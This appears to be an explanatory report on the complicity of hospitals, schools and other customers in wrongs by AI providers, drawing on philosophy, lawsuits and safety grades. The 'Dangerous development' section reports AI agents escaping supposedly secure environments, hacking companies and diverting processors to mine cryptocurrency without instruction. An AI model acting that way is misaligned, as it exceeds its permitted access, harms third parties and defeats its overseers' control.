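# Complicity of businesses and institutions that rely on unsafe AI providers

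## AI customers and the ways they can be involved in wrongdoing

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence, such as schools, banks and hospitals, rent a model from one of a few large companies or buy software from a firm that does. Some of those large companies have public records of accidents, broken safety commitments or weak safeguards. Whether their customers share the blame is a question of complicity, which moral philosophers and lawyers already knew from older cases, such as banks that lend to dictators and shops that sell clothes made in sweatshops.

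A provider is a company that develops an AI model and supplies it to others, and a customer is any business or institution that uses the model or builds on it. Complicity means blameworthy involvement in a wrong committed mainly by someone else, called the principal wrong. The argument mostly concerns known safety failures, meaning harms, broken commitments or inadequate safeguards that are on the public record and that a customer could reasonably have learned about.

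### From the provider to the patient

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions between appointments. It buys one from a software firm, which has no model of its own and rents one from a large provider. The provider trains the model, adds basic safety filters and sells access over the internet. The software firm writes standing instructions that the model receives before every patient's message, connects the model to the hospital's leaflets and appointment system, and may add its own filters. The firm is an integrator because it builds a provider's model into its own product. The hospital is a deployer, meaning a customer that uses an AI system in its own operations or offers it to the public. It decides which patients see the chatbot, what they may ask and whether a nurse reads the answers. The patient is the end user and probably doesn't know that three organisations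 helped produce the reply.

Nobody in this chain sees all of it. On the accounts of Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, and Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, control and knowledge divide roughly like this in the hospital's case:

| | Controls | Knows | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model, its basic filters, its updates | The model's limits and known faults | How the hospital will use it |
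| Software firm | Instructions, connected data, extra filters | How it built the product | The inside of the model; daily use in the hospital |
| Hospital | Who uses the chatbot, for what, under what supervision | What a wrong answer could do to a patient | Faults that others found further up the chain |
| Patient | The question, some personal settings | Their own symptoms | Nearly everything else |

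Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the hospital may never hear of a fault further up the supply chain. The companies there may keep what they know to themselves for commercial reasons, they may be unaware of the fault, or the fault may lie in how the parts combine and appear only once the chatbot is in use. Neumann and Singh imagine such a combination in a workplace support chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The employer's database retrieves recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the whole as a mental health crisis, and a general-purpose model, working from a crisis plan, writes a therapeutic reply. The employee's moment of stress is now recorded as a high-priority case, with a formal report on file.

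*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) points out that an update to a base model can introduce new errors into a product without the deploying organisation knowing about it or being able to reverse it. A hospital that carefully tested its chatbot in March may be running a rather different system by June. If harm follows, the software firm that built the chatbot can blame the model, and the model's provider can blame the way the firm integrated it.

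Real supply chains are longer than the hospital's. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces who supplies, funds or works with whom, starting from 36 model providers and using an automated search of news stories, press releases and company blogs. After filtering, the dataset contained 4,520 organisations and more than 37,000 links, counted month by month. In one entry, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. An IBM client could therefore be helping to pay for OpenAI's work without having signed anything with OpenAI, just as the hospital has signed nothing with its provider. The map is densest around the large providers and misses private deals, so contracts like the hospital's are among the least likely to appear in it.

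*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes placing liability for a failure in any layer of a system on whoever controls that layer. Under this rule, a document that names the hospital as the chatbot's owner would not by itself make the hospital liable for parts it doesn't control. Control can also move. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a downstream company that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the organisation that uses the system, and would add other parties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This approach fits the hospital's case better, because the hospital chose to put a chatbot between itself and sick people, and nobody else controlled that choice.

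Much of what worries critics of AI customers is outside the customers' control. A hospital, for example, has no say in what its AI provider sells to teenagers or trains next. If responsibility always required control over the harm, the hospital would not be responsible for any of that. But a charge of complicity usually starts from contribution, which is anything a customer supplies that helps a provider act as it does, such as money, data or reputation.

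### Four different wrongs

Someone who accuses the hospital of wrongdoing may have any of four things in mind, and arguments go astray when people slide between them.

The most obvious way is through harm from the hospital's own chatbot, such as when it tells a patient with chest pain to wait until after the weekend. The hospital may then be a wrongdoer in its own right. It owes its patients care, it chose the tool and it decided how much checking to do, and negligence in any of this would be its own fault even if the provider had a spotless record. The software firm and the provider may also be at fault, but the hospital can be held to account without a theory of complicity. Hopkins and colleagues mention the example of Air Canada, which ended up arguing over liability after its chatbot misinformed customers about the airline's policies.

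In the remaining cases, someone else is mainly responsible for the wrongdoing, and the question is whether the customer is complicit. The provider's other products or customers can cause harm that doesn't involve the hospital's chatbot. Suppose the provider also runs a companion app that encourages a vulnerable user to self-harm. The hospital did not make, sell or recommend the app. But its fees, which reach the provider through the software firm, help keep the provider in business, and its name may make the provider's client list more impressive.

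An AI provider may also endanger everyone by developing more and more powerful systems. Even if the harm never happens, the provider may wrong people by exposing them to the risk without their agreement. If a hospital is a customer, those people include its own patients and staff. The fees customers pay for ordinary, useful products can help fund the research behind these systems.

Wrongs in production happen before the sale. Cen and colleagues trace the supply chain as far back as the people who label training data. If a labelling firm exploits its workers, or a provider trains on writers' work without their permission, the product was made wrongfully, however well it performs. Changing provider may not avoid the problem, because competing providers can share a source. The same dataset lists one labelling company, Scale AI, as a supplier to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, though this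 is not evidence of how Scale AI treats anyone. The hospital's purchase cannot have caused work that ended before the hospital became a customer, so the complaint must be that the purchase helps to fund the next round of labelling or that the hospital benefits from the last one.

These wrongs need different remedies. More testing and a nurse who reads the transcripts may deal with bad advice to patients, but they will do nothing about the provider's companion app. Leaving the provider would end the hospital's support for the app and the risky research, but it would harm patients if the replacement model gave worse medical advice. So a hospital can be blameless towards its patients but complicit in its provider's conduct, or the other way round.

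### Cause, blame and duty

A customer can help cause a provider's wrongdoing without being complicit in it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a deliberately undemanding test of causation, the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Suppose a reckless project costs ten million dollars and twelve customers pay the provider a million each. No single payment is necessary, because the other eleven cover the cost. Yet each is a necessary element of some group of ten payments that is just enough, so each is a cause. By this test, a great many customers are causes of what a provider does with its revenue, and so are its landlord and its electricity company. If causation were enough for complicity, so many parties would be complicit that the charge would hardly be worth making.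 Theories of complicity disagree about what else is required, and about whether an accomplice must be a cause at all.

People easily assume that whoever caused a harm is to blame for it. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame and liability. They think this goes too far, since causing something is only one condition for being morally responsible for it. The agent must also have had a practical alternative and been able to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people expect from one another.

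Under these conditions, an agent can act wrongly without being blameworthy. Suppose two hospitals signed identical contracts with the same AI provider, and that buying from it is wrong. The first signed after reasonable checks, before the press had reported on the provider's unsafe practices. The second signed after reading those reports. Both acted wrongly, but only the second is blameworthy. A third hospital might have read the same reports and signed because the provider's chatbot saves lives and has no substitute. It would be claiming a justification, which is stronger than an excuse, because if the claim holds, the purchase was not wrong.

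Blame concerns what has already happened, but a customer often most needs to know what to do next. Porter and colleagues follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating moral responsibility for what has happened from role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a position. The hospital that could not have known about the failures when it signed is not to blame for signing, but once it learns of them, it may still have to question the software firm, press for changes or prepare to leave. Porter and colleagues' tests for a fair duty include whether the agent can actually carry it out and whether it conflicts with the agent's other duties. A hospital may struggle with the second test, since it also has duties to the patients who rely on the chatbot.

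### Whether a hospital can bear blame, and who else does

So far this report has treated the hospital as an agent with duties and faults, but some philosophers deny that it can be one. In the classic defence of corporate agency, Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of lines of authority and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's own. On this view, when a procurement committee approves a contract under the hospital's rules and for the hospital's purposes, the hospital itself has acted intentionally.

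*Group Responsibility* (List 2019), which builds on List's joint work with Philip Pettit, sets three conditions for any responsible agent: it can make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, it has the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and it has freedom and control in choosing. A hospital with an ethics committee, a purchasing office and more than one bidder seems to meet these conditions, whereas the pedestrians in a stampede do not. List's motivating case is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy about safety, yet no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the disaster. List denies that the company must therefore have been responsible, since morality may sometimes leave nobody responsible for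 a harm.

A better argument is based on how groups decide. List uses the example of a court of three judges, and the same pattern can occur in a hospital committee. Suppose the committee renews the chatbot contract only if the provider's record is acceptable, the chatbot is safe and the price is right, and it votes on each point separately.

| | Record acceptable? | Safe for patients? | Price right? | Renew? |
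|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hospital renews, although every member thinks it should not. Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, replies that arguments of this kind neglect strategic behaviour. Member A, foreseeing this outcome, could vote "no" on safety and stop the renewal, and because members can influence the result in this way, they are responsible for it. This reply seems right for three people in a room, but it is less convincing where the finance office, the clinicians and the IT department each settle one point months apart. Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) adds that members may have excuses that the organisation lacks. For example, the buyer may never have seen the safety reports, and the doctor who saw them may have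 had no say in purchasing, whereas the hospital as a whole had the reports and made the purchasing decision.

Other critics hold that an organisation has no mind with which to intend anything, and that punishing it means punishing members who may be innocent. The worry about punishment is serious for a public hospital, where a fine takes money from patients' care, but it counts against fines more than against the judgment that the hospital did wrong. Assessing complicity also doesn't require settling this dispute. Porter and colleagues think an institution's moral agency is ultimately reducible to that of its members, but they still find it useful to start with the institution when it is unclear which individuals decided.

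Blaming the hospital does not excuse the people in it. List holds individuals responsible to the extent that they knowingly and voluntarily carried out the group's decisions, authorised them, or designed the organisation that made them. In the hospital, those people would be the managers who ran the purchase, the board that approved it, and whoever wrote purchasing rules that gave no weight to a supplier's safety record. List sees no reason to expect their individual shares of responsibility to add up to the hospital's.

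In practice, someone more junior often gets the blame. Porter and colleagues describe a "liability sink", in which the person nearest the machine takes the legal consequences, often because that person is the easiest to sue. After an Uber vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. A nurse who passes on the chatbot's bad advice runs a similar risk, and may share some of the fault for what happens to that patient. But the nurse is far less responsible for the provider's conduct elsewhere than the buyers and the board, who chose the provider and can cancel the contract.

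## Whether AI providers are doing wrong

A customer can only be complicit if there is a wrong to be complicit in. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's call for a boycott, like any charge of complicity, therefore depends on a claim about the provider. Most of the case against providers fits an argument with four premises:

1. The provider knowingly imposes a serious risk of harm on other people.
2. Those people have not consented to it.
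3. The provider's precautions are inadequate.
4. Neither the benefits nor the lack of a better alternative justifies the risk.

If all four hold, the provider wrongs the people it exposes, even if some of them also gain from its products.

Few people dispute the premise about consent. Users accept terms of service, which is thin consent at best, but a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to an image generator has not consented at all, and neither has anyone who would die in a disaster caused by a future system. A government does not consent for its citizens by letting development go ahead if its legislature just hasn't got round to regulating it. The serious disagreements are about what providers know, how good their precautions are and what could justify the risk.

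### Harmful products

The best documented case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask it to undress a real person in a photograph. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* attributes that figure to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It covers 11 days and includes 23,000 images of children. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualized images of women. Both estimates imply a total of about four and a half million posts, but the higher one also counts images of men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images, and another AI model judged that 2% of them showed people who looked 18 or younger. These figures are inexact, but the case against xAI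 would be about as strong if there were a tenth as many images.

xAI may not have foreseen the scale of this, but it had little excuse for not looking. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. X has filed three annual risk reports under that EU law, and none of them assessed Grok. Once the images were all over X, xAI certainly knew. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades published by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale technological risks, includes a record of what the company did next. On 4 January X threatened users who made illegal content. By the middle of the month it had restricted the feature on X, but people could still make the images in the separate Grok app and post them. The benefit to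 set against all this was some entertainment, so all four premises hold.

Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January. The inquiry was still open in October, when, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. The European Commission had not finished its own inquiry by 3 December. In July Jess Asato, a Labour MP, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as a test of an AI firm's liability for its outputs. The inquiries and the court case will settle whether particular companies broke particular laws, but customers don't have to wait for them, because there is little doubt about what Grok produced.

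The evidence against OpenAI is harder to assess. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They later alleged intentional misconduct as well, citing internal documents that they say show OpenAI consciously removed long-standing safety protocols in the weeks and months before Adam died. Another couple allege that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with a sedative, and that the combination killed him. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that it has since replaced the version involved. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting profit first "despite knowing the danger".

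These are allegations, and ChatGPT has so many users that some of them would have killed themselves whatever it wrote, so a lot depends on what OpenAI knew and what it chose to do. The most troubling case may be the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the suspect's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. The company banned the account eight months before the attack but did not tell the police, and the suspect opened another account. OpenAI at first defended its decision by saying that the account had shown no credible or imminent plan. Its chief executive later apologised, and the company made its rules for contacting police more flexible. If the reports are right, OpenAI had a far more specific warning than the general knowledge that some of its users are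 dangerous or fragile.

Other large providers have also been sued over harm to users. Joel Gavalas is suing Google over the suicide of his 36-year-old son, alleging that the Gemini chatbot had drawn his son into a romantic relationship. Google says Gemini referred the man to a crisis hotline many times. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers and endangered children. The verdict carried $375 million in penalties, but it concerned the safety of Meta's platforms, not its chatbots in particular.

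The most serious report about Anthropic concerns military use of its model Claude. The Washington Post has suggested that Claude, as part of a Pentagon targeting system, may have been involved in the strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. If Claude was involved, his answer does little to defend the company's precautions, because a company can't supervise a use it doesn't know about.

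### Weakened commitments

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It retreated from that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to reverse the change. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

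Breaking a promise wrongs the people who relied on it. A published policy is weaker than a promise, because companies usually keep the right to amend their policies, and Anthropic amended this one openly. Whether anyone has a complaint depends on who acted on the old version. An engineer may have taken a job because of it, or a hospital may have signed a contract. Most seriously, legislators may have held back from regulating because the companies seemed to be regulating themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the new grades suggest the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

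The retreat matters mainly because providers can no longer answer doubts about their safeguards by pointing to a pledge to stop if those safeguards proved inadequate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped to grade the companies, thinks they now plan to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The companies can reply that pausing alone would only let a rival take the lead. That is a real reason to continue, but if they all act on it, the least careful company sets the pace for the rest.

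### Dangerous development

In July 2026, AI agents running internally at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. At Alibaba, an agent in training opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had instructed it to do this, and the company's firewall detected the activity before the research team did.

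From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), adds that frontier training now runs with no live internet access. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it stopped its most valuable work when something went wrong, but it counts against the company that containment had failed again only about two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

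These incidents did limited damage, and critics and some AI researchers worry more about where the research leads. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judges current models low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

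Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests that no industry should impose a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year on any member of the public. The 10% risk over a decade that Hubinger estimates is about 1% a year, a hundred times that limit, and everyone on Earth bears it. Nobody has a reliable method for producing such estimates, and his covers the whole field. But even if he is too pessimistic by a factor of ten, and Anthropic accounts for only a tenth of the remaining risk, the company would still be at the limit.

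So providers can hardly deny that they knowingly impose a serious risk, unless they think their own senior staff are badly mistaken. They can more easily argue that they take adequate precautions or that the risk is justified.

### The grades

The most systematic comparison of precautions is the Future of Life Institute's index. In its July 2026 edition, three of the six graded areas correspond roughly to the three groups of evidence above:

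| Provider | Overall | Score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
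| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against an absolute standard, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the area scores.

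This method has weaknesses. The institute can't check what companies report about themselves, and it admits that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. A few indicators also measure agreement with the institute as much as safety, such as whether a company answered its survey or endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little. But these weaknesses can't explain a gap as large as the one between 2.66 and 0.65, or why no company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful systems.

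### If the disaster never comes

Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to impose a risk when no harm follows. For example, if everyone is alive and well in 2040 and the AI systems that frightened people in 2026 have turned out to be harmless, philosophers could still disagree about whether the developers wronged anybody.

Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman, the gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Stephen Perry argued in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995) that a risk is not in itself a harm, and on his view the woman is no worse off than before. If wronging people means making them worse off, she has no complaint. Saying that the risk alone wrongs her also raises a practical worry. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of violating someone's rights already violates them. If any chance does, every driver wrongs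 every pedestrian on the route.

Claire Finkelstein, in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), argues that risk is itself a harm because people have an interest in not being exposed to danger as well as in not being hurt. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), argues that it harms people by reducing their freedom. If someone hides traps on several of the paths across a field, a walker who misses them all still had fewer safe paths to choose from. Oberdiek's account fits advanced AI fairly well, because nobody can move out of its range.

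Sven Ove Hansson offers an answer to Nozick's worry in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, except where the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving can pass this test because pedestrians also ride in buses and ambulances, and drivers need licences and insurance. AI development passes less easily. Its benefits may be very large, but a farmer with no internet connection bears the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in Anthropic and gets much less in return.

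Finkelstein and Oberdiek have the stronger position on the central question. Most people would think that the sleeping woman has a complaint, and it would be strange if her complaint depended on which chamber held the bullet. Perry's side can still hold that the man with the gun acted very badly without wronging her in particular, but this makes little difference to complicity. Someone who hands car keys to a drunk friend has helped with something nobody should do, even if the friend gets home safely.

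The dispute affects when complicity can begin. If imposing an unjustified risk is itself wrong, a provider has already done wrong when it trains a dangerous system without adequate precautions, and its customers may be complicit from then on. If there is no wrong until harm follows, nobody could be charged with complicity in human extinction before it happened, and afterwards nobody would be alive to make the charge. Luck still affects what a provider owes afterwards, since a near miss leaves no harm to compensate. None of this applies to a risk that the provider can justify.

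### The providers' defence

Careful developers justify their work by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better for them to be at the frontier than to leave it to careless developers. In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic calls its own position a calculated bet of this kind.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if only careless companies lead, and 10% if a careful company is among the leaders. The careful company's model might still cause the catastrophe, but the company's presence makes everyone safer. The people it puts at risk would be worse off if it shut down, so they seem to have little ground for complaint.

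Events at the Pentagon in early 2026 give this some support. Anthropic refused a contract that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It lost the contract, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks on 28 February, two days after Anthropic published its refusal. So a more cautious company did behave differently, and a competitor did step in. But the competitor's terms were not fixed, since OpenAI soon added language against domestic surveillance after a public backlash.

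The defence is weak because a careful company's arrival could easily raise the risk of catastrophe instead of lowering it. Another strong competitor gives every company a reason to hurry. If the careless companies respond by cutting more corners, the chance of catastrophe might rise from 15% to 18%. Nobody can measure whether the careful company is raising or lowering the risk, and a company that earns billions if the bet is right is not the best judge.

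The defence also holds only if the careful company stays careful. A company that weakens a pledge because of its rivals becomes more like the companies it was meant to improve on. The four companies that have weakened pledges for this reason are the four with the highest grades from the Future of Life Institute.

Anyone who sincerely relies on this defence should also want rules that bind everyone, since such rules would remove the need for it. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has expressed support for a pause. Their support depends on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders can verify, which is consistent with the defence. But none of them has defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide. The institute also found that leaders at OpenAI, Google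 DeepMind and xAI sound more reassuring in public than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justify.

On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked San Francisco Superior Court to reject this way of thinking altogether. The four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, another of Musk's businesses, to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Broadband Breakfast reports that the nonprofits object that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products as inevitable. They have a point, since a chemical company could not excuse a leaking plant by arguing that a rival's would leak more.

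The legal claim is narrower. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) emphasises bioweapons and cyberattacks, and the plaintiffs accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. Private parties can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, so the nonprofits argue that they have had to divert resources from other work. Their right to sue therefore depends on this small loss rather than on the possible catastrophe. If the court dismisses the case because the loss is too small, it will not have decided whether the companies are wronging anyone.

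Even if the defence succeeds, it covers only what a company must do to stay at the frontier. That does not include generating images that undress strangers, which no provider needed to do to keep up with its rivals.

### Which providers, and what to do when unsure

The conclusion that xAI did wrong over Grok's images is about as firm as such conclusions get. OpenAI probably did wrong if the reports about Tumbler Ridge are accurate. It certainly did wrong if it knowingly removed safeguards that protected suicidal users, but no court has yet established that it did. The claims against Google and the report about Minab are less settled, and a customer could reasonably suspend judgment on both.

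Ranking the companies by how dangerous their development is gives a different order from ranking them by safety grade, because those with the best grades also build some of the most capable systems. Mistral has the lowest grade, but the only incident listed against it is a theft of its code by hackers. A poor safety programme at a company well behind the frontier may endanger fewer people than a better one at the front. However, some less advanced developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models fared worst. Customers worried about extinction and customers worried about what a chatbot writes to teenagers could rank the providers differently and both be right.

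Whether frontier development is wrong depends on how large the risk is and whether the providers' defence works, and informed people disagree about both. The case that it is wrong currently seems stronger, because the companies' own people estimate the risk to be so high and the precautions received such low marks. That case is much less certain than the case against Grok.

A customer doesn't need to be certain that a provider is doing wrong before acting. A hunter who thinks there is a one in five chance that the shape in the bushes is a person shouldn't shoot. A hospital deciding whether to stop using a chatbot has a harder choice, because going without it may also hurt someone. The hospital has to weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the provider's wrongdoing against how much patients might be harmed by losing the chatbot. A school that wants an image generator can choose among several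 at similar prices, so even a moderate suspicion is enough reason to pick a different one. A hospital with a tool that saves lives and runs on only one company's model needs much stronger reasons to give it up.

It also helps to identify which doubt matters. If the hospital is unsure whether a provider removed safeguards, it can ask the provider and read how the company responded to earlier incidents, which is more informative than an overall letter grade. But the provider can't settle whether anyone should be building such powerful systems. If the hospital is unsure about that, a one-year contract would at least let it reconsider before paying for three more years of the research.

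## Contributing to another's wrong, and how much

Suppose a provider discovers that the safeguards in its consumer chatbot, which steer suicidal users towards help, also shorten conversations. Its staff warn that some users depend on those safeguards, but the provider removes them anyway, and several users die. The provider is clearly the principal wrongdoer, but a cloud company runs the model on its servers and sells access to it, software firms and school districts pay for it, and millions of people use it for free. One way to decide which of them are complicit is to ask who contributed to the wrong, and how much.

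### Making a difference through someone else

The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that principals and accomplices both change the world, and that accomplices do it by affecting what principals do. He is replying to the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that a brave man must refuse to support the lie, which may come into the world and even rule it, but must not come through him. This makes it sound as if wrongs happen whatever anyone does, and all a person can do is avoid taking part. Gardner answers that a wrong can't come through someone who has no effect on it.

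Someone who pays a hitman causes a death but is not the killer. Gardner defines killing as causing a death other than by contributing to someone else's killing. A father who leaves his toddler locked in the house without food for a month kills her, but if he fails to stop someone else from poisoning her, he doesn't kill her, though he may be complicit. Similarly, the cloud company and the school districts did not remove the chatbot's safeguards. If they are complicit, it is because their servers and fees affected what the provider did.

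In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) argues that this distinction has more to do with language than with morality. Suppose a man asks a friend to murder his enemy, and there is a 60% chance that the friend will do it. Another man builds a machine to kill his own enemy, with the same chance of success. Both enemies die. The two men seem equally to blame, although only one acted through another person. Bazargan-Forward concludes that both are liable for culpably causing a death, and that cases like these don't need a separate idea of complicity.

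He is persuasive about these two men, who both wanted a death and set out to bring it about. But a school district did not ask the provider to remove anything, and the provider was free to spend the district's fees on better safeguards. Even if complicity is only a kind of causing, customers' causal contributions are usually of a weaker kind. Gardner similarly argued in *Moore on Complicity and Causality* (2008) that accomplices' causal contributions vary in type.

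Gardner also counts some failures to prevent a wrong as complicity. He doesn't think this makes everyone responsible for policing everyone else, because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. A school district has no way to monitor a provider's safeguards, but the cloud company can see far more and could switch off the servers, so it has less excuse for doing nothing.

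For Gardner, a person is complicit in a wrong only if their help contributes to it. If a burglar breaks in with borrowed tools, the lender is complicit, even if the burglar could have managed without them. If the burglar leaves the tools in the van, the lender has only tried to be an accomplice, which may be wrong in a different way.

Gardner discusses an arms dealer who defends himself by saying that somebody else would have made the sale. Gardner replies that the dealer made his own deals and prevented some similar deals by his rivals, but he can't treat these as cancelling out unless he sold the arms in order to prevent the rivals' deals. A cloud company might similarly argue that a competitor would have hosted the chatbot. This is a real defence if the company took the contract in order to impose stricter safety terms than the competitor would have. If it took the contract for the money,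 the defence fails because imposing stricter terms played no part in its decision.

None of this covers what people do after the wrong is complete. Gardner sets aside companies that profit from cheap infrastructure built by slave labour. If they commit a wrong, it is not that they brought about the slavery. A review of Gregory Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* suggests that someone who hides a crime contributes to a second wrong, the evasion of justice. If a school district learned of the deaths and agreed to keep quiet about similar conversations with its own students, it would be complicit in the concealment, and perhaps in later deaths, but not in the earlier ones.

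### Very small contributions

A school district may be one of an AI provider's tens of thousands of paying customers, and its fee may be too small to affect anything the provider does. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks cases like this show that complicity can't depend on causation. His best-known example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. The city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent, so Kutz bases their responsibility on their intention to take part.

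Björn Petersson, a philosopher at Lund University, defends the causal requirement. He points out that a tiny effect is still an effect, and that a small share of something terrible can be terrible. Historians now put the deaths in Dresden at up to 25,000, or about three for every airman. An effect also still counts if nobody can trace it. Petersson borrows an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which a company has to dump waste that causes a rare cancer. The company alters the waste so that it causes a common cancer instead. It is no less responsible, even though nobody can now link any particular death to it.

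Suppose, though, that with one plane fewer exactly the same people would have died. Petersson notes that some theories of causation don't require a cause to make a difference at all. For those that do, he offers an undemanding version of the requirement. An act can be a cause of an event if, without the act, one of three things would have been true:

- the event would not have happened;
- it would not have happened in the same way;
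- it would not have happened at the same time.

Every airman meets this condition, because without his bombs the destruction would have differed in some detail. But so does the mother who posted a letter that ended up in a pilot's pocket. Petersson answers that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for causal involvement, and that blame need not be proportional to the size of the contribution.

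His best argument for keeping a causal requirement comes from the cod fishery off Newfoundland, which collapsed from overfishing. It would probably have collapsed even with one fewer trawler, so no single crew made the difference. The crews weren't taking part in a joint project either. If responsibility requires a decisive individual effect or an intention to take part, none of them was responsible. They differ from everyone else in Canada because they caught the cod. AI customers are more like these crews than like the airmen. A school district in Ohio and a bank in Madrid have no common plan, and may not know that they use the same model.

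Petersson also describes a blind young neo-Nazi whose mother secretly swaps his swastika badges for innocent symbols. He joins a violent march, fully sharing the marchers' aims, and the sight of him calms things down. Petersson would blame him for trying to contribute, but not for the violence.

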